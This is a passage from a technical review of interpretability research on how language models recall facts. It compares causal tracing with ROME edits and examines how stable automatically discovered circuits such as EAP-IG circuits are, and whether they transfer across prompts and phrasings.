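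These results may not apply to facts learned in pretraining. The researchers trained on every film for ten passes, using a small set of sentence patterns. Each route was weaker on its own when they trained less aggressively, and when they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films. In the Wikipedia test, the first actor's name and the last token together still recovered nearly all of the performance. The single routes also looked weaker when the right name had to be the top prediction rather than one of the top five.

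### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

If several layers can supply a fact, the layer with the strongest tracing effect may not be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME to write a false answer into the MLP at each of those layers. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.90.

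At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation to explain in these figures, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably came from failures at that layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Across these methods and several versions of the editing task, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage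 points. So the lack of a relationship is not just a result of nearly every edit succeeding.

Tracing was most useful when the editing task resembled tracing itself. In that task, the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result for each fact. Rewording the prompt can also change the tracing result, so tracing is even less reliable as a guide for a single edit.

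Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in processing the subject, whether or not that step is where the model stores the fact. They didn't run editing experiments, but ROME's results on GPT-J allow a rough test. In LLaMA and Qwen, the main paths end at around layers 5 and 8 on average, and even the alternative paths usually end well before the last few layers. If GPT-J is similar, few facts should need any processing at the subject in layer 21 or 25 of its 28 layers, so edits there should usually fail. However, ROME scored above 96% on average at both layers.

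The proposal could still be correct for edits in early layers, and GPT-J may process subjects for longer than the newer models do. But the late edits fit better with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in others. ROME adjusts the subject's vector until the model gives the new answer. This could work at any layer from which later attention can still carry the change to the final position. It would also explain the poor results at the last layer, where no attention follows the MLP to carry the change to the prediction.

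A direct test would edit the same facts in LLaMA at layers on the main path and at skipped layers of similar depth. If the edits worked equally well at both, an edit would not have to change a necessary step to succeed.

Redundancy may matter more for deleting a fact than for replacing it. In the two-head example, one strong new signal could change the answer, but removing "Paris" requires disabling both heads. That may be why most of LLaMA3-8b's answers survived when Chen and colleagues erased neurons. Tracing doesn't solve this problem. Hase and colleagues found that it was also a poor guide to which layer to edit for erasing a fact.

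## How much automatically discovered circuits vary

If a model can reach the same answer by several paths, two searches for its circuit may return different results. With automatic methods, researchers can easily check this by rerunning a search with other prompts or settings and comparing the circuits. Most of these checks have used three tasks other than factual recall: tracking names (the IOI task), comparing numbers (giving a war an end year later than its start year) and making verbs agree with nouns.

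### How EAP-IG builds a circuit

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately on every prompt takes a lot of computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all these patches at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the sending component's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs by a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the result changes with the receiving component's input.

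EAP's estimate fails when the gradient is zero at the clean activation but not elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, an edge's activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increases the logit difference by 4, and raising it further has no effect. The gradient at 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero even though restoring its clean activation increases the logit difference by 4.

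*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to fix this. It calculates the gradient on several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs and takes the average:

score = (corrupted output − clean output) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) ÷ m

The paper uses five blends (m = 5), the last of which is the clean input. If the activation in the example rises evenly from blend to blend, the gradients are 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. They average 3.2, so the score has a size of 3.2, much closer to the true effect of 4.

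The method then averages each edge's score over all the prompts and builds the circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step it considers only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and adds the one with the largest absolute score. It stops at a chosen number of edges and deletes any component that receives no input from the rest of the circuit.

Each stage can change the outcome. The scores depend on which corrupted prompt the researcher pairs with each clean one, and on how well the gradients approximate real patching. The averages depend on which prompts are in the dataset. During selection, a small difference in score can determine whether an edge is included, and losing one edge can keep out others. If an edge that connects a component to the circuit narrowly misses selection, the edges leading into that component can't be added through that connection.

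### Capitals and countries

The closest test to factual recall is the capital–country task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. GPT-2 Small is given "Tirana, the capital of" and should continue with "Albania". The corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. Over 190 examples, the model favoured the right country by 6.12 logits on clean prompts and the other capital's country by 6.72 on corrupted ones. The paper rescales faithfulness so that these two results count as 100% and 0%. A circuit with 85% faithfulness therefore favours the right country by about 4.2 logits.

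The scoring method mattered more here than in the number task. EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by at least 20 percentage points at every size tested, compared with around 10 points for small circuits in the number task. Scoring each edge by actually patching it did not clearly produce better circuits than EAP-IG. Patching edges one at a time can miss edges that matter only together.

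The paper also searched for a circuit for the reverse task, in which the model should complete "Albania, whose capital" with "Tirana". The two circuits had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 for edges, while most pairs of unrelated tasks scored between 0.05 and 0.15. For circuits of equal size, 0.4 means that each shares about 57% of its edges with the other. Each circuit also worked well on the other's task.

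Circuits transferred less evenly to and from a third task, in which the model reads "diamonds, and other" and should name the broader category, "gems". The category circuit reached 61% faithfulness on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit reached only 20% on the category task. The Jaccard index of their components, which is the same in both directions, was 0.58. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

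These results show that an automatic search can find a small, faithful circuit for one factual relation, and that part of it serves the reverse relation. The paper didn't repeat the search on different samples of countries or on reworded prompts, so it doesn't show how much the capital–country circuit would vary.

### New samples and new wording

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation on the three non-factual tasks. They first measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 Small by patching it on every prompt in the names and numbers tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

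Scores that differ so much between prompts can still have a reliable average. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. The variation therefore matters most when the dataset is small or many edges score close to the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then compared whole circuits found with EAP-IG. In the first experiment they used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts and allows repeats. In the second they generated new prompts of the same kind, and in the third they paraphrased the existing ones. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for the five combinations of model and task used in all three.

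| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, numbers | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, numbers | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The figures are better evidence that circuits vary in each experiment than that one source of variation is larger than another. Resampling the same prompts (bootstrapping) changed circuits far more than rewording them did, even though a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse at reproducing the model. For names in Llama-3.2-1B, their answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for newly generated prompts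 and 16% for paraphrases. The experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

When circuits are small, a difference of one edge also changes the index a lot. In a separate comparison of settings, the circuits for names in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. Circuits for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small had an index of 1.00 under bootstrap resampling, but with the usual settings such a circuit consisted of one edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a threshold that only the one-edge circuit meets in their results.

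### New settings

Méloux and colleagues found the lowest overlaps when they kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. For numbers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven versions of the search. The median circuit came from a version of EAP-IG that summed the scores and replaced activations with averages. A version that took the median of the scores and swapped in activations from the corrupted prompt produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the median circuit was only 0.086.

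Part of that gap comes from the circuits' different sizes. They had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one. But they shared only three edges, so size does not explain the whole gap.

Another of the seven versions helps to separate the effects of the two changes. It summed the scores, as the median circuit's version did, but swapped in activations from the corrupted prompt. Its circuit had 16 edges and an index of 0.571, or 16/28, so all its edges were also in the median circuit. Changing only the replacement activations had therefore removed edges without adding any, so nearly all the new edges that appeared when both changes were made must have come from taking the median of the scores instead of their sum. A few prompts with very large effects can dominate a sum but have little influence on a median,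 so the two may favour edges that matter in different prompts.

The circuits of 28 and 10 edges disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. These rates don't show whether the two circuits compute the answer differently. Switching from sum to median made much less difference for verb agreement, where the index was 0.84.

Circuits that overlap little with one another can still draw on a common pool of edges. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the number task in GPT-2 Small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the four most common each appeared in 83–92% of them. Three of these carried the output of an MLP block, either to the next block or directly to the model's output. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing one of the four most common edges affects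 it no more than losing an edge found in only a few searches. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core.

### A better score for each edge

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three problems. Resampling variance is the change in the discovered circuit when a new batch of similar prompts is used, and rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance means that a single circuit reproduces the model's behavior much better on some prompts than on others. The paper proposes a different remedy or explanation for each.

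For resampling variance, they changed how EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG gives every blend of the inputs equal weight, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the amount the activation actually changes at that step, then adds the results:

CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(aₖ − aₖ₋₁)

a₀ is the activation on the corrupted input, and aₖ is the activation on the clean one. The example below rescales one from their proof. The input moves from corrupted to clean in three steps, and two edges each contribute to the result.

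| Edge | Change in activation at each step | Effect per unit at each step | True effect and CEAP score | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Edge A changes most during the step in which it has no effect. EAP-IG spreads that change over all three steps and ranks A above B, although B contributes more. CEAP correctly ranks B above A.

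Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the edges' effects are additive. In a transformer, these effects are only partly additive, because later components apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream.

To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues took roughly 10,000 prompts for each task, drew four samples of 1,000 and searched for a circuit with each sample. They did this separately for each template in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's four circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that patching the excluded edges puts the model in states that the scoring didn't account for, and that the resulting errors can hide the benefit of a better score. Researchers can therefore reduce some of the variation between samples by improving the discovery method, but a circuit that is found more consistently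 is not necessarily a better account of the model.

### Different circuits for different templates

The variance caused by rephrasing prompts was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts with various templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The overlap within groups is an important control, because a search that mostly returned noise would not have produced it.

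The groups matter in practice. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right verb forms for the second prompt 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. This margin was 0.07 with the circuit found on the second prompt, but −0.22 with the circuit from the first, meaning that the model favoured the wrong forms. Each circuit had more than 700 edges, but their Jaccard index was only 0.13.

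These two prompts differ in structure as well as wording. In the first, the next verb has to agree with "senators", so the model has to move information about grammatical number from near the start of the sentence to the final position. In the second, the verb has to agree with "parent", which is already at the final position. It would be surprising if the model used the same edges for both. Such differences may explain much of the split between the groups. If so, the split is weak evidence about paraphrases that keep the problem's structure.

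The name-tracking templates are closer to ordinary rewording. They describe two people going to a place, working there or having an argument, with the names in varying order. Wu and colleagues report that circuits depended on the template for this task too, in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. However, the GPT-2 Small circuits for this task were not very good. Even with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the total, their behaviour differed from the full model's by more than 20% on average.

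Wu and colleagues also cite a February 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, who used a different search algorithm and found that circuits are specific to prompts but fall into families. Franco and colleagues propose describing circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues object that there are endless templates, so a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, and no one can be sure how an intervention will behave on an untested template.

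That objection is more serious the more families there are, because the search would never end if every new template had its own circuit. But Wu and colleagues' 30 verb-agreement templates produced only two clear groups in GPT-2 Small. If a few families cover most phrasings, a researcher could describe each one and check which one a new prompt belongs to. Wu and colleagues point out that there is currently no principled way to predict this from the wording.

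They also tested whether training models to use few non-zero weights would merge their circuits for different templates. The models were trained on Python code, and one task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34, but it was higher in two ordinary models, at 0.37 and 0.38. The overlap between unrelated tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same few parts for every task.

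### How the test affects the faithfulness score

When two searches return different circuits, an obvious way to choose between them is to see which is more faithful. Miller and colleagues found that this score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The IOI circuit that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small originally scored 87%. That test replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

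- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Swapping in activations from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages.
- Ignoring token positions also lowered the score.

The edge-based test with separate positions best matches the original claim about the circuit, so a score far above 100% on it is worrying.

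The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On the IOI circuit, calculating the percentages first also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

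Wu and colleagues later examined this sample-wise variance. They found that extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour hardly changed between the clean and corrupted versions, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore recommend averaging before dividing. Near-zero denominators explain the extreme scores well, but Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, which a few such denominators can't produce.

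In one test, Miller and colleagues examined a factual recall circuit that Nanda and colleagues had identified in 2023, which Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. They ablated everything outside the circuit in two ways and counted how often it ranked the right sport above the other two. When they swapped in activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit was right 0% of the time. It did much better when they used average activations instead.

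Random guessing would score 33%, so a score of 0% means that the swapped activations were pushing the model towards the wrong sport. Activations averaged over many athletes favour no particular sport. Ablating the whole model showed the same contrast, with about 33% for averages and 0% for swaps. In Li and Janson's terms, swapping causes spoofing as well as deletion. Miller and colleagues note that the original study aimed to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute it. Still, reporting only one of the two scores would have been badly misleading.

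Sometimes the ablation even determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose workings were known because researchers had compiled it from a program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only when ablation means setting it to zero. Three search algorithms had earlier seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

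### What carries over to factual recall

The choice of ablation also affects which components belong in a circuit for "The capital of France is". The circuit can leave out components that promote cities in general if researchers swap in activations from a prompt about Italy, but it needs them if activations are set to zero. Both this dependence and the instability of edges near a cut-off come from the method, not the task.

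The sizes of these effects can't be carried over to factual recall. An overlap of 0.086 for numbers in one Llama model, or almost none between two groups of verb templates, predicts little about the overlap for capitals. In verb agreement, a new template can change which word the model needs to consult. A paraphrase of a factual prompt normally keeps the same subject and relation, so there is some reason to expect more overlap. But Chen and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons that mattered for different phrasings of many facts, though they compared neurons, not edges.

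Factual circuits may be more sensitive to resampling because fewer prompts are available. A program can generate thousands of sentences about people exchanging gifts, but there are fewer than 200 countries. Wu and colleagues left out the capital–country task because it had too few examples. If the scores for facts vary between prompts as much as EAP's did for names and numbers, with a standard deviation equal to the mean, an average over 190 examples has a standard error of about 7% of the mean, more than twice that for 1,000 examples. The best evidence against this is that Kukreja and colleagues got almost identical rankings of attention heads from random halves of their factual prompts. However, a circuit cut from a much longer ranking of edges could still be unstable.

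None of these studies reran an edge search for a factual relation on resampled subjects, several templates and different settings. The capital–country task would be a good place to start, because GPT-2 Small takes little compute to run and a faithful circuit is known to exist. Rerunning the search on bootstrap samples of the 190 examples would show how much the circuit varies when the wording stays fixed. Researchers could then judge whether a new template or a different ablation changes the circuit by more than resampling does.

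## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Suppose a researcher reruns the search for a capital–country circuit on a new template and finds a circuit that shares few edges with the old one. The model may compute the answer differently for the two templates. Or it may compute the answer the same way both times, and the search may have picked two of the many sets of edges that work about equally well. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the overlap in edges, without testing what the edges do.

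### Evidence that the model works differently

Wu and colleagues found two families of verb-agreement circuits, and Franco and colleagues' *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports families of name-tracking circuits. Both findings fit the idea that the model works differently for different prompts. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, the 2026 paper also reports that the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals under different templates while keeping its overall role. Two circuits could therefore contain the same head and still work differently.

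Search noise also doesn't explain all of the variation in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The models in this study rate text, for example for grammar, rather than recall facts. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–80%, while circuits for different rating tasks overlapped by 24–49%. When the instruction was reworded, also renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. In the worst case, circuits for two versions of one task overlapped about as little as circuits for two different tasks.

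These patterns rule out a search that picks edges purely at random, but not one that favours one of several equivalent routes for each format. To rule out the second possibility, researchers have to run a circuit on prompts other than those used to find it.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a task whose rule never changes. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of words. They searched for a circuit with each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC,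 tests the edges one by one and removes each edge that barely affects the model's predictions.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, while circuits from the same band, found with different words, scored 0.385. The gap between these two measures was reliably above zero in every model but never exceeded 0.032. Most of the variation therefore had nothing to do with frequency, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

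The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy in their own condition and 86% in the others. But circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two bands of more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words had more edges. Their results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation. On that task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference in accuracy reversed in four of the five models. Even so, a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of rare-word prompts can't fully replace one found on those prompts.

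To look for a common mechanism, the researchers collected the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, these edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A stricter core of edges found in all five conditions did much worse, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. If a step can run through any of several edges, different searches will keep different ones, and the strict core may contain none of them. A researcher who looks for a single capital circuit by keeping only the edges common to every template could miss steps for the same reason.

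They also added the edges that they describe as specific to one condition to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition where they had found the edges and by 73.3 points in the others. But in all five models the gain matches the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute negligibly to closing that gap. They therefore probably added every edge of the full circuit that was outside the strict core. If so, the experiment confirms that circuits transfer but provides little evidence about edges unique to one condition.

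The researchers also patched the model's internal state at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the patch worked best late in the network, at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b. By then the state may already contain the answer, which the patch can transfer however the model arrived at it.

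### Testing edges or whole components

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to MLP block B, but not the edges from A to C and D. An edge-level evaluation gives B the clean output of A but gives C and D the corrupted output. A source-level evaluation gives all three the clean output, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. The source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the search returned.

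Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation can greatly inflate a circuit's measured accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the strict core was about 12% accurate at edge level, and source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. The inflation was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 points. Source-level evaluation can also hide real differences between circuits. If two circuits connect the same components differently, it restores the missing connections in both, so they look equally good.

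Miller and colleagues' edge ablations on the IOI circuit showed that the stricter test doesn't always give the lower score. Whether extra edges raise or lower a score depends on whether the information they carry supports the right answer or works against it.

### Whether the tests could detect a real difference

Successful transfer is informative only if the test would have failed for two different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. The contrast resembles the conflict between a false statement in the prompt and a stored fact.

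Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs there did the opposite. The researchers then ran the circuit search on these six models:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.789 | Accuracy stayed at 99.9% of its original level |
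| Different rules | 0.211 | Accuracy fell to 57.7% |

The model only had to rank the right rule's answer above the other rule's, so 57.7% is close to guessing. The method can therefore detect two different mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The mechanisms behind two phrasings of a factual question probably differ much less, and the control doesn't show whether the method would detect a subtler difference in a large pretrained model.

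The search also either kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit would still contain that edge and would still work. This is a serious limitation for factual recall, because the standard account depends on what happens at the last subject token and at the final position.

The transfer test could also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers added edges to the strict core, they did find a small advantage in all five models, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. They attribute it to the ablation method, because it nearly vanished when they set activations to zero. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little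 room for an advantage to appear. When the researchers used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. Weak specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible.

### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Ajay Mahale reaches a different conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He asked whether two competent analysts who chose different but defensible settings would give a regulator the same explanation of a model. He ran 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. About 48% of the statements named the early layers as dominant,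 and 44% named the late ones.

Among circuits of the same size, two statements differed 27.46% of the time, compared with 42.30% for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. However, two circuits can lead to the same statement without sharing an edge, and the median pair had only 4% of its edges in common.

Mahale then recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.28% of prompts on average, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

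kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, and kappa is 0. If they make exactly the same errors, kappa is 1. In Mahale's study, kappa was 0.0146, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones another got right. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

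Circuit size can explain part of this result. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, about as often as random guessing between the two names. Circuits that barely perform the task wouldn't be expected to succeed on the same prompts. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuit sizes with 95% accuracy, so poor accuracy can't explain all of it.

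The comparison may also be invalid because kappa is only meaningful if both circuits are run on the same prompts, and in this study the random seed determines which prompts are sampled. The paper doesn't explain how prompts were matched across seeds. If the prompts differed, agreement would be at chance level whatever the circuits computed. Comparing only circuits with the same seed and prompt variant would remove this doubt.

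### Why the two studies seem to conflict

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word | Tracking names |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| What changed between circuits | Word frequency and the sample of words | Search settings, prompt variant and the sample of prompts |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
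| Test of function | Average accuracy on other conditions | Whether circuits get the same prompts right |

The difference in measures may explain much of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits prompt by prompt. In the four larger models, the circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, and average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of prompts if both were 88% accurate, and on about 92% if both were 96% accurate. The observed agreement is therefore roughly what chance would produce, so kappa might be low for these circuits too.

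A low kappa between accurate circuits is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Such circuits fail on only a few prompts, probably those where the right answer scores barely above the alternatives, and small disturbances from the ablation could determine which of these each circuit gets wrong. High average accuracy is also limited evidence of a common mechanism, because two different procedures can both be right most of the time.

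The tasks and settings also matter. Copying follows one simple rule, whereas a model can track names using several cues, such as a name's position and whether it has appeared before. Small circuits for tracking names might keep different cues and so fail on different prompts. Mahale also varied the ablation, so some of his circuits may differ because each kind of ablation tests something different about the model. A fair comparison would use accurate circuits of equal size from his study and test them on one set of prompts with one kind of ablation.

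### A high score from the wrong mechanism

A circuit can even transfer well by doing something the model doesn't do. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found this with the hand-built IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit is supposed to find the repeated name, John, and suppress it, which leaves Mary. They added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. In another version, Mary appeared three times. The circuit's supposed procedure should fail on both altered prompts.

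| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit kept working while the full model got worse. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The original circuit includes the paths that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not the equivalent paths from later mentions of "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore kept it from detecting that "Mary" was repeated too, so it correctly suppressed "John". In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divided its attention about equally between the two names.

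The researchers' new circuits for the changed prompts kept all 26 attention heads and all 110 edges of the original. The circuit for the second version added 10 edges and the one for the third added 20, so their edge overlaps with the original were 92% and 85%. The researchers built them by restoring missing paths to the original circuit, which makes reuse more likely, but they also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found no important new ones. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The model thus used much the same components for all three kinds of prompt, even though the original circuit was misleading about how it handled two of them.

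### A transfer test for two phrasings of a fact

The same kind of test could show whether a model recalls capitals differently when the wording changes. Suppose researchers find one circuit with prompts like "The capital of France is" and another with prompts like "France's capital city is". Each has 200 edges, and they share 80, so the Jaccard index is 80/320, or 0.25. The researchers then score both circuits at edge level, on both phrasings, using countries that neither search included. All the numbers in this example are invented.

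| Circuit | "The capital of France is" | "France's capital city is" |
|---|---|---|
| **If the circuits are interchangeable** | | |
| Found with "The capital of France is" | 90% | 86% |
| Found with "France's capital city is" | 87% | 91% |
| **If the mechanisms differ** | | |
| Found with "The capital of France is" | 90% | 35% |
| Found with "France's capital city is" | 30% | 91% |

The circuits share the same number of edges in both cases, so overlap alone could not distinguish one case from the other. In the interchangeable case, the first circuit scores 5 points less than the second on "France's capital city is". To judge whether this gap matters, the researchers would repeat the search with the same wording but different countries. If the circuit from that search scored 87%, a loss of 4 points would be normal, and the change of wording would account for only 1 more point. In the other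 case the loss is 56 points, far more than repeating the search would explain.

Transfer might also succeed in only one direction. If the first circuit worked on both phrasings and the second worked only on its own phrasing, the first might simply contain more of the necessary edges, as the circuits for rare words seem to have done. Intermediate scores, such as 60%, would suggest that the phrasings share only some steps.

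Based on the studies above, the researchers should keep the circuits the same size and check how well the full model does on each phrasing. A circuit score far above 100% of the full model's would suggest the kind of artefact that Nainani and colleagues found. The researchers should also treat the last subject token and the final position separately, since "France" comes near the end of one prompt and at the start of the other.

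Even a good transfer score would show only that a circuit can produce the answer when the rest of the model is ablated. The model might normally use other components for that phrasing, just as it may never use the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by deleting the edges found only in the first circuit and seeing which answers get worse. If answers to "The capital of France is" got much worse than answers to the other wording, the model would be relying on those edges mainly for the first wording, even if the circuit could handle both.

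### The closest tests on factual recall

No published study appears to have run this transfer test on two phrasings of the same fact. Chen and colleagues came closest to the deletion test with their erasure experiment, which suggests that, for many facts, the model relies on different neurons for different phrasings. But they tested neurons rather than circuits and didn't check whether the neurons for one phrasing could support another.

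In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, Llama and Phi models on invented biographies and searched for circuits with EAP-IG. They then took circuits found for facts that appeared at one frequency in training and ran them on facts that appeared at another. They did not vary the wording of the prompts. They suggest that circuits do badly on rare facts because the model represents those facts poorly, rather than because the circuits lack the capacity to recall them.

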